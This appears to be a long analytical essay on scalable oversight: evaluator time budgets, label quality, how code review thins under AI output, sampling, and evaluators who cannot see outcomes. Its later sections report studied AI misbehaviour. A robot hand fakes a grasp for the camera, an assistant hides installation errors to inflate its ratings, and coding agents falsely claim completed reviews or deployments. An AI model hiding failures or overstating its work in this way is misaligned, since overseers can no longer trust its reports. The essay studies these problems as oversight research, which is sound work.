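In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the central case is one in which people could understand any single action an AI system takes if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes too many actions for them to do this every time. He thinks this case is more important than the one people often picture, in which no human could ever understand the system's actions. A developer then has to decide how much human work to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. A good method of oversight gives better verdicts for the same human time.

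He concedes that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget. But he expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that an entire project scrutinizing a dangerous action by such a system would miss the danger, but quite plausible that evaluators would miss it in the few minutes each action gets in practice.

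The argument assumes that evaluators will judge an output correctly if they have enough time. Saunders and colleagues' evaluators had no time limit and still missed most of the planted flaws, and non-specialists on GPQA remained far behind specialists after half an hour of searching. Shlegeris could answer that a project can hire specialists and give them weeks. This makes his claim more plausible, but the time it requires then includes specialists' time, and a pharmacologist's time is harder to buy than an engineer's.

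According to Shlegeris, a review process of acceptable quality can still fail in two ways. Its throughput may be too low, so the budget doesn't pay for enough verdicts, or its latency may be too high, so verdicts arrive too late. Suppose the hospital's agent produces a code change every ten minutes and a proper review takes an hour. In an eight-hour day the agent produces 48 changes and one engineer reviews eight. Six engineers would solve the throughput problem, but every change would still wait an hour. If the agent may not continue until someone has approved its last change, it is idle for 60 minutes out of every 70, however many engineers the hospital hires. High latency also harms training that collects verdicts as it runs, because the system's behavior may have changed by the time a verdict arrives.

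### Eight thousand quick verdicts or four hundred careful ones

A developer with 400 hours of evaluators' time can buy 8,000 verdicts of three minutes each or 400 verdicts of one hour each. Suppose the quick verdicts are right 60% of the time and the careful ones 90%. A verdict that is right half the time is worthless, so what counts is how far its accuracy a exceeds one half. If verdicts are +1 or −1, they average (2a − 1) times the true value, with random noise around it. Averaging n independent verdicts reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so each verdict is worth roughly

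(2a − 1)²

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved that the number of online crowd workers needed to bring a task's error rate down to ε is proportional to log(1/ε)/q. Here q is the average of (2a − 1)² over the workers, and a is a worker's probability of answering correctly.

A quick verdict is therefore worth 0.2² = 0.04 and a careful one 0.8² = 0.64:

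8,000 × 0.04 = 320 against 400 × 0.64 = 256

The careful verdict is worth 16 quick ones but takes as much time as 20, so the quick ones come out slightly ahead. If quick verdicts are right 58% of the time instead of 60%, their total falls to 205 and the careful ones come out ahead. The formula also undervalues very accurate verdicts when only a few people judge each output. If 20 quick evaluators judge each of 400 outputs independently, their majority is right about 81% of the time, less often than one careful evaluator.

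The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. Karger and colleagues assume that whether one worker errs tells us nothing about whether another will err on the same task. If 40% of the outputs contain a flaw that nobody can find in three minutes, all 20 evaluators approve those outputs, and the majority is right 60% of the time, just like each of them. In general, if ρ is the correlation between two evaluators' errors, n verdicts on an output are worth about as much as

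n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 20 verdicts are worth 1.9, and no number of verdicts is ever worth more than two.

Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators give a rough idea of ρ. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their errors had been independent, two evaluators' verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The correlation was 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors. This is plausible for people who all check a program with two or three simple tests. With that value, the 8,000 quick verdicts in the example are worth about 30, compared with 256 for the careful ones.

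Collecting one quick verdict on each of 8,000 different outputs has the same problem, because the reward model averages the verdicts and learns the evaluators' shared mistakes too. Karger and colleagues also assume that the average worker is right more than half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the reading evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time, and a majority vote among such evaluators tends to become less accurate as the group grows.

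### What experiments with fixed budgets found

A developer need not choose one kind of verdict for the whole budget. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) writes the choice as a constraint, in which a quick preference costs 1, a true label together with a preference costs ρ (here a price), and

ρ × (number of true labels) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ budget

In the example, a careful verdict takes an hour and a quick one takes three minutes, so spending 200 of the 400 available hours on 200 careful verdicts leaves time for 4,000 quick ones.

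Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested such mixtures on text classification tasks. They priced correct labels at $1 and weak labels at 10 cents, and trained the model first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. With $65 to spend, buying only weak labels worked best. The best share of weak labels fell to nine in ten at $257, three in ten at $1,025 and none at $4,097, while accuracy rose from 70% to 87%. Weak labels help a good deal at first, but eventually only better labels improve the model.

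Mallen and Belrose got their weak labels from a small language model, so their experiment only loosely resembles judgments by hurried people. It is still relevant to Shlegeris's conjecture that larger models might learn from far fewer labels, which would leave people more time for each one. On exam questions, 256 correct labels did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after ten examples. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy for GPT-4o-mini.

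*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human preferences, at an estimated $1.30 each, with preferences from an AI judge, at one or two cents each. For $1,000 a developer gets 769 human examples or, on general helpfulness, about 98,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic examples gave better results at every budget where the researchers tried both, but most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. All of them came from one generator and one judge, so buying more mostly repeated what the model had already learned, which is another case of the shared errors problem. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of three models on helpfulness and for none on summarising.

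At $13,000, mixing the two sources gave no advantage over using the better one alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mallen and Belrose, who found that mixtures help at moderate budgets and who used the better labels last. Banerjee and colleagues also used another AI model to measure success, which may favour outputs from models trained on an AI judge's preferences.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs barely improved the reward model, while pairs that people and AI systems had checked together improved it steadily. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise recommends putting more effort into each label when human labels are scarce, by having the evaluator pick the best of several outputs instead of the better of two. It estimates that finding the best of N takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout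 tournament. Picking the best of eight takes seven comparisons, not three, so evaluators need more time than the formula implies unless they can take in all eight at a glance, as with images.

Paying more doesn't guarantee more care. Karger and colleagues cite a finding that higher pay on crowdsourcing platforms brought faster answers but not better ones. A developer who wants evaluators to spend an hour on each verdict has to make sure that they do.

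### Human checks at fixed points

An organisation can concentrate human time on a few decisions instead of giving every output the same few minutes. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried this with AI agents that carried out social-science studies from the research question to the draft paper. A person had to approve the question, then the strategy for separating cause from correlation, and finally publication. The person made the first two decisions before they could see the results, so attractive findings couldn't influence those decisions. Fixed programs, not code written by the AI model, prepared the data and ran the statistics.

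Across 200 runs on four datasets, 16% of the studies with these arrangements had a critical failure, compared with 72% when the same model worked without them. The largest gap, 16% against 88%, was on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, the dataset that appears least often in published research. In one run, the AI reviewers detected that the groups being compared had already been drifting apart before the policy began, but their early drafts played the problem down, and the person at the last check refused to publish.

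The 16% figure needs careful interpretation. By the paper's own criteria, 35% of the studies with human checks still lacked a credible strategy for establishing cause, so "critical failure" must mean something narrower than that. The three expert reviewers were not told which version had produced each study, but only studies with human checks could end in a documented refusal to publish, so the reviewers would have been able to identify some of them.

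A smaller experiment separated the checks from the fixed programs, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Critical failures | With human checks | Without human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI model | 45% | 70% |

The fixed programs made the larger difference in both columns. With them in place, the human checks cut the failure rate by a further 15 percentage points, or three runs out of 20.

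Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for dividing a reviewer's attention. For each stage of the work, the share to spend on a check specific to that stage is

λ = (1/A) × ln(χnA/Z)

where n is the number of candidate outputs the AI system generates, χ is higher when those candidates are similar in quality, and A and Z are the productivity of the specific check and of general supervision. With A = 3, Z = 1 and χ = 1, two candidates call for 60% of the attention and four for 83%. If χnA is no greater than Z, the formula recommends no specific check at all. The researchers did not estimate these quantities or record how long anyone spent at a check, so the study can't say whether three checks use human hours better than the same hours spread over the whole work.

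When a check happens also limits what it can catch. If the hospital had the engineer spend her twenty minutes on the agent's plan before it wrote any code, she might well notice a wrong threshold, but she could not notice a reversed comparison that the agent had not yet written. Catching that would take a later check or an automatic test with a patient whose correct dose the hospital already knows.

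## When outputs are too long or too many to read

The hospital engineer can correctly judge every change she reads and still approve a bad one she never opened. Suppose the AI agent sends her forty changes a day, each about a page long, and she needs ten minutes to judge one properly. All forty would take nearly seven hours. She has two hours, so she reads twelve changes and approves the other 28 without opening them. Spending an hour on each change would make this worse, because she would read only two.

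An evaluator who has too little time for each output misjudges some of those she examines, and one who has too many outputs misses problems in those she never opens. Both problems come from a shortage of hours, and reviewing for seven hours a day would solve them until the agent sped up again. But an evaluator who is rushing needs to slow down, while one with too many outputs needs fewer of them or a way to choose which to open.

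### A single output that is too long

Length causes a similar failure within one output. By line 2,000 the engineer was skimming, and she missed a reversed comparison that she would have understood at once had she read it. The mistake was visible on a single line, so catching it didn't require deep reasoning.

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared program. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others. They distinguished the strain of reading one huge change from the strain of keeping up with many. Of the developers who answered the question about size, 47% ran into changes that were too large about half the time or more. 60% said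 this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 13% said it happened less often.

The number of lines is still a poor guide to how much work a review takes. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out in *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) that a short reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. In the engineer's change, the 2,900 lines of renamed variables and routine tests need far less thought than the hundred lines that calculate doses, if she knows which are which.

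A common remedy is to split a long code change into short ones. Thirty changes of 100 lines are easier to understand than one of 3,000, but they add thirty items to a queue that may already be too long, and someone still has to check that the parts work together.

An evaluator who doesn't finish a long output still has to rate it, and its length is one of the few things she can see without reading. Goldfarb and colleagues' novice, who might judge a medical answer by its tone or length, is in this position. The cue has some value at first, because a thorough answer often needs more space. But suppose that evaluators choose the longer of two equally good reports 60% of the time. In the reward model's formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a lead of

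ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points

which the reward model gives to length itself. Training can then earn reward by padding, and as the reports grow, fewer evaluators finish them and more of them fall back on length.

### What happened to code review

Software development offers the best measurements of what people do when there is too much to read, because review tools record who commented on what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target after ten months. Total pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes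 to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the table doesn't prove that reviewers stopped reading. But one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said of authors in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

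He and colleagues found no signs of damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and the study's measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The number of merged pull requests, which the company had set as its target, rose as planned but did not reflect that people were reviewing less of the code.

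Human review thinned across the whole queue at this company, not just for AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to have a human reviewer and drew about 9% more comments after the goal was set. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case for higher output and perhaps an extreme one for the load on reviewers.

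Bodkin and colleagues measured comments and reviews in public AI projects at 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes without detectable AI use, and 36% as many on changes with it. Much of this fall comes from longer changes, so it doesn't show that reviewers were paying less than half as much attention. The published counts imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use also drew about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, so their lower rate per line reflects their greater length. Comments can also become rarer because automated tools have removed the small mistakes that people used to point out.

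Bodkin and colleagues found that the share of changes with any human review stayed near 80% where they detected no AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when they weighted projects by their number of regular contributors. The largest fall was among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Their share stayed near 40% in projects that were active throughout the study, so most of the fall comes from bulk changes in other projects. These accounts were identified by volume alone, and many of their changes may be routine updates that few people would have read anyway.

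### Studies that seem to disagree

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, but many of the projects may review little of anything. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9% of the agents' changes had no review, compared with 34.5% of the people's.

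AI tools did most of the reviewing. In those shared projects, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones, according to Duma and colleagues. A quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix something, compared with under 2% on human changes. A missing review doesn't mean that nobody read the code, because the developer who started the agent may have read it on her own screen, which leaves no record.

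Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different set of public projects over time and found that human review of agent-written changes became more common. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people. Developers who had merged agents' work unchecked seem to have become more careful.

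Yet the same data can support a gloomier account. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had launched the agent, compared with 21.5% for human changes. Agents' work looks better reviewed than people's if she counts as an independent reviewer, but worse reviewed if she counts as the author. I think she is closer to an author when she wrote the instructions, because she shares any misunderstanding that went into them. But she didn't write the code, so she may still catch the agent's own mistakes by reading it. Agarwal and colleagues thought counts like these couldn't settle how well agents' work is reviewed, so they turned to developers' written accounts of their work.

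### How much of the output gets checked

The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the share of outputs that an organisation can check:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

with a maximum of 1. G is the number of outputs, V is the amount of human checking capacity, and κ is how much of that capacity one output uses. The share m can be checked mechanically, for instance by a test that a computer runs, and it doesn't depend on how many people are available.

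If machines can check 20% of the outputs and people have capacity for half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of outputs doubles and nothing else changes, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines could check everything, the share would stay at 1 however many outputs there were. The formula covers only capacity, not which outputs people choose, how well they check them or how many of the unchecked ones are wrong.

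He and colleagues' company had 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the changes. If we leave machines out and assume that each review takes as much effort as before, the formula predicts that the share of changes with a human review would fall from 89% to about 43%, but it fell only to 68%. The share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, close to the predicted 19%. This is a rough comparison from one company, but it is consistent with careful reviewing staying limited by the number of people, while the rest of the coverage came from quicker approvals, which lower κ.

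Gan's m covers only checks that somebody runs and that settle whether an output is right. A comment from an AI reviewer may not settle that, so the 84% of changes with an AI review don't all belong in m. About half of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR report benchmark results that someone could in principle check by rerunning the code, but the conference doesn't do this, so its m is close to zero.

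Reviewing has also kept up with submissions at ICLR, at least in number. Submissions grew from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while reviews grew 16-fold and have stayed at about four per paper since 2021. This is partly because from 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, so reviewing capacity grew with the number of papers. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, although it was only 404 in 2019. Reviewers' confidence in their judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, mostly before 2024. This requirement depends on authors being qualified to review one another, so the hospital couldn't copy it with an AI agent as the author unless it was willing to rely on AI reviewers.

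### Reading a random sample

An organisation that can't read everything can read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a share p of the outputs is bad, reviewers notice a bad one with probability q, and they read n of them, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 changes in a year, 1 in 200 is bad, and reviewers read 100 at random. If they notice every bad change they read, they have a 39% chance of finding at least one. If they notice 60% of the bad changes they read, the chance is 26%. In either case they will probably find none, although 50 bad changes have gone through.

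A clean sample of 100 changes doesn't rule out a bad rate as high as 3%, or 300 bad changes in the year, because even perfect reviewers would get a clean sample at that rate about one time in twenty. At the true rate of 1 in 200, perfect reviewers would have to read about 600 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad change, and reviewers who notice 60% of bad changes would have to read about 1,000.

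These numbers barely depend on the total, which makes sampling attractive as output grows. Six hundred readings work about as well for a million changes as for 10,000. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether teams understand their own work, and they use the same arithmetic. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

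Sampling measures how bad the outputs are but removes very few of the bad ones. In the hospital's year, the 100 readings would catch an average of 0.5 of the 50 bad changes. Sampling works better in training, where a reward model generalises from people's judgments to outputs they never saw. But the reward model can learn to penalise a flaw only if the flaw appears in the sample and an evaluator notices it. A flaw found in 1 in 200 outputs will usually be missing from a sample of 100.

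### Sorting by risk

Reviewers catch more if they read the changes most likely to be bad. Suppose a simple rule marks 1,000 of the 10,000 changes as risky, for example because they touch the dose calculation, and these contain 40 of the 50 bad ones. A random sample of 100 marked changes would include four bad ones on average, compared with 0.5 in a random sample of 100 from all the changes. The probability that the marked sample includes at least one bad change is 98%.

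The other ten bad changes are among the 9,000 that nobody opens, and the sorting rule gives no warning if more bad changes end up there. A developer could use 20 of the 100 readings on unmarked changes, but those would have only a 2% chance of including one of the ten. They would show that the rule had failed badly, but not that it had just started to miss a few more. This matters most if the developer also trains the agent on reviewers' verdicts, because the agent then loses reward only for mistakes in the marked changes.

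Reviewers have long sorted changes informally by who wrote them. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to read a colleague's work lightly if she had a good record. Now they often can't tell how closely she checked what her AI tool produced, and one said that every change needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's. AI tools may offer another way to sort changes. In the survey, 25% of the developers who answered questions about their use of AI for review used it to rank the parts of a change by priority, and 13% used it to rank whole changes. Newman and colleagues didn't measure how many serious mistakes ended up at the bottom of those rankings.

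Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest choosing which outputs to check by what depends on them. In their view, an unchecked claim does no harm while it is only an idea but becomes a liability when someone builds on it. They therefore propose decision gates, points in a project where a named person must either check the claims that the next stage relies on or explicitly accept that they are unchecked. One of their examples is OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical manuscripts, which had reached different stages of verification. OpenAI later revised or withdrew some. Under this approach, a mathematician could leave most of the manuscripts unread and check a theorem before using it in her own proof. Their article is a commentary and doesn't test the idea. The approach also requires people to know which work relies on which claims, and in a large program that can be as hard as understanding the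 code itself.

### Summaries of summaries

When an output is too long, an AI system can summarise it in stages. It might condense each ten pages of a 200-page report into one, then condense the resulting 20 pages into two for the evaluator to read. She can check each summary page by reading only the ten pages it came from. This form of decomposition suits material in which each part makes sense by itself.

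Stages make the checking easier to divide, but they don't by themselves make it shorter. Checking all 20 summaries at the first stage means reading all 200 pages, plus the summaries. The checking takes less time if several people share it, or if they check only some of the summaries, in which case the chance of catching an error again depends on how many they check.

Omissions are the main danger. If an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has an 81% chance of surviving two and a 73% chance of surviving three. Nothing in the final summary shows that the detail is missing. An accurate summary of the engineer's 3,000 lines could describe the change as renaming variables, adding routine tests and adjusting a comparison with a kidney threshold, and she would have no reason to suspect that the comparison was backwards. Even with the source at hand, Saunders and colleagues'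 evaluators missed most of the flaws planted in summaries.

A summary can instead serve as a guide to the original, with each statement linked to the lines it describes. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI in code review, and 79% of those who answered used it to understand a change or guide their reading. Of those asked about descriptions of changes, 47% said that descriptions missing necessary context had become less common since AI-assisted programming arrived, while 20% said they had become more common. Yet 42% said they now spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often, against 25% who said less often. AI-written descriptions may therefore be fuller but still not make clear why the author wanted the change.

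### Letting an AI system review first

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, which no team of people can, and could pass on to people only the changes it doubts. If it flags 70% of the hospital's 50 bad changes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, people have about 530 changes to read. Only 35 of those are bad, so about 14 out of 15 flags are false alarms. People would have far fewer than 10,000 changes to read, but still over five times the 100 they could manage before.

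There is little evidence on how well AI reviewers work in practice. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' pull requests on GitHub that had comments only from AI tools with those that had comments only from people. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 with only AI comments and 68.4% of the 1,176 with only human comments. The researchers also examined 98 pull requests that developers had closed without merging after only AI comments. In 60.2% of them, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious problem, and the researchers classed the rest as noise.

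These results don't show that the AI comments caused developers to abandon the changes. Human reviewers may have left no comments because a change didn't interest them, and such changes are often abandoned. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't score the comments on merged changes, so noise may have been just as common there. A lower merge rate would be welcome if the AI tools had stopped bad changes. To judge an AI reviewer as a filter, we would need its false positive rate, which we can't get from merge rates.

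In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI review had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. But developers who used or encountered AI review more did not report less difficulty keeping up, on any of four measures of use or exposure. Those who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely explanation is that people with too much to review turn to AI, so the result doesn't mean that AI review adds to the load. The answers are also self-reports from one company, where 9% of invited developers responded. Still, 82% of respondents had already used AI review, which is evidence against the idea that adopting it is enough to solve the problem.

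AI comments also need checking. Among developers who described how they responded to such comments, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Developers rated it more useful for authors to take on some of the work, for example by going through an AI review and fixing what it finds before asking a colleague to look. Authors can then filter out false alarms before the reviewer sees them, at least when they understand the code well enough to recognise them. But almost half of those surveyed said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change.

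A good filter also makes the bad changes it misses harder to find. After the AI reviewer has flagged 35 of the hospital's 50 bad changes, 15 remain among the roughly 9,500 it passed, or about 1 in 630. A perfect reviewer would have to read about 1,900 of the passed changes to have a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 600 changes without the filter.

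## When an output's effects are out of the evaluator's sight

An evaluator can read everything in front of her and still approve a failure that happened out of her sight. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was really holding the ball, so they rewarded it in good faith. Unlike cases where an output's effects have not happened yet, the hand had already missed the ball when they judged it, and a second camera would have corrected their verdicts by showing the miss.

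### Rating a belief about what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of such cases. They distinguish states, meaning what is actually true at each step of a task, from observations, meaning what the evaluator sees of it. Different sequences of states can produce the same observations, as a grasp and a near miss did on the video. The evaluator forms a belief, which gives a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of states s that might lie behind her observations o. She then rates the observations by the average value of those sequences:

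rating(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

G(s) is the value she would give to s if she saw everything. Apart from random errors, she prefers the output with the higher rating. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen the states, so training favours whatever looks best to her. Real people don't average over possibilities as carefully as this evaluator does, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

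An agent can raise its ratings in two undesirable ways. It can make the evaluator overestimate its work more than she otherwise would, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It can also sacrifice real value to make her underestimate its work less, which they call overjustification. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, an agent that gets the best possible ratings without being truly optimal must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal agent that ordinary RLHF would not have chosen.

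### An installation in numbers

In their example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way carries an extra penalty, which is adjustable and set to 1 point here.

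If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has probability q, she rates this log

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q

A failure that the evaluator can see gets a rating of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore earns a better rating than showing it unless q is above 5/6. The table gives the average value and average rating of each choice in two situations.

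| Assistant's choice | True value (50% chance of success, q = 0.5) | Rating | True value (10% chance of success, q = 0.9) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the assistant should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but it gets the highest rating by hiding them. This is deceptive inflation. In the second, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that she rates this choice lowest. She gives the highest rating to attempting CUDA anyway, because a logged failure at least shows that the assistant hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points. When Lang and colleagues simulated the two situations, ordinary RLHF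 produced exactly these choices.

A more suspicious evaluator would fix the first situation, since the assistant would log its errors once q was above 5/6, but no level of suspicion would fix the second. There, trying CUDA with the errors hidden gets the same rating as stopping when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds, so stopping never gets a higher rating.

The example also shows why expertise and time don't solve this problem. An expert might know how often CUDA installations fail and so choose a better q. But she would still have to give the same rating to an assistant that hid a failure and one that sensibly stopped, because both leave the same log. Rereading the log wouldn't help her tell them apart. Extra time helps only if she can inspect the computer, which may take just a minute.

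### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could attribute her feedback to what she thought had happened. If she praised the robot hand because she believed it was holding the ball, the system would learn that grasping is good, not that hovering in front of the ball is. Lang and colleagues found that, with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of her beliefs, a developer could recover all of her values except for differences that average to zero under every belief she forms (and a constant added to all values, which doesn't matter). They call these unrecoverable differences the ambiguity.

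The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, a developer can infer from her ratings only that she values a success at 10 points on average. Her true values are 10 for each case, but the average would be the same if she gave 0 to a success with the messages left on and 20 to one with them switched off. A developer who inferred the second pair of values would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

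In a second example, the ambiguity disappears. The assistant's task is to install NumPy, a Python library, and by default a successful installation leaves no message. The assistant can also produce a long log, which the evaluator dislikes reading. With ordinary RLHF, a trusting evaluator got an assistant that skipped NumPy, and a distrustful one got an assistant that produced the long log. When training accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, both got a quiet installation, the best choice.

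Across four simulated settings, two from each example, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory did not determine the answer there. They also simulated the evaluator and wrote her beliefs themselves. They proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values.

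People don't really form probabilities over whole sequences of states, so Lang and Forré later modelled beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. The evaluator's belief is then a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present, and her rating is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much she values the feature. A developer who knows her beliefs about enough different outputs can solve a system of equations for the weights.

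In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. She never believes any of the code is insecure, so her ratings contain no information about how she values security, and even a reward function that favours security holes fits them perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole she does notice, makes it possible to infer how she values security, even though she still misses the first hole. She can see all the code in this example, so the method could in principle also correct for what she sees but fails to understand.

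The developer has to know both what the code contains and what the evaluator believed it contained, which is a lot to ask. A developer who already knows where the security holes are needs the evaluator's feedback only to learn how much she minds them. Lang and Forré show that a developer could manage with a less exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, as long as it can express everything the true one could. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

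### Agents that report on their own work

Lang and colleagues assumed that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state, not on what the agent decides to tell her. But coding agents now work for long stretches and then write a report, which may be all the user reads.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that required reviewing a set of files, such as auditing a billing service for security problems. They asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. All the files fitted within every model's reading limit. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent, yet agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these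 incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Across models, the combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues had spread the evidence over many files because simpler jobs did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates describe demanding reviews, not everyday use.

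*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 435 reports from recorded everyday sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The developers had chosen to log their work on public projects, and the researchers could not determine whether some claims were true, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

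Many of these misleading reports describe real work. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version and the old program was still running. If the hospital's agent did this, the engineer could approve a good correction to the dosing software while the wards kept using the faulty version.

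The mistakes also tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

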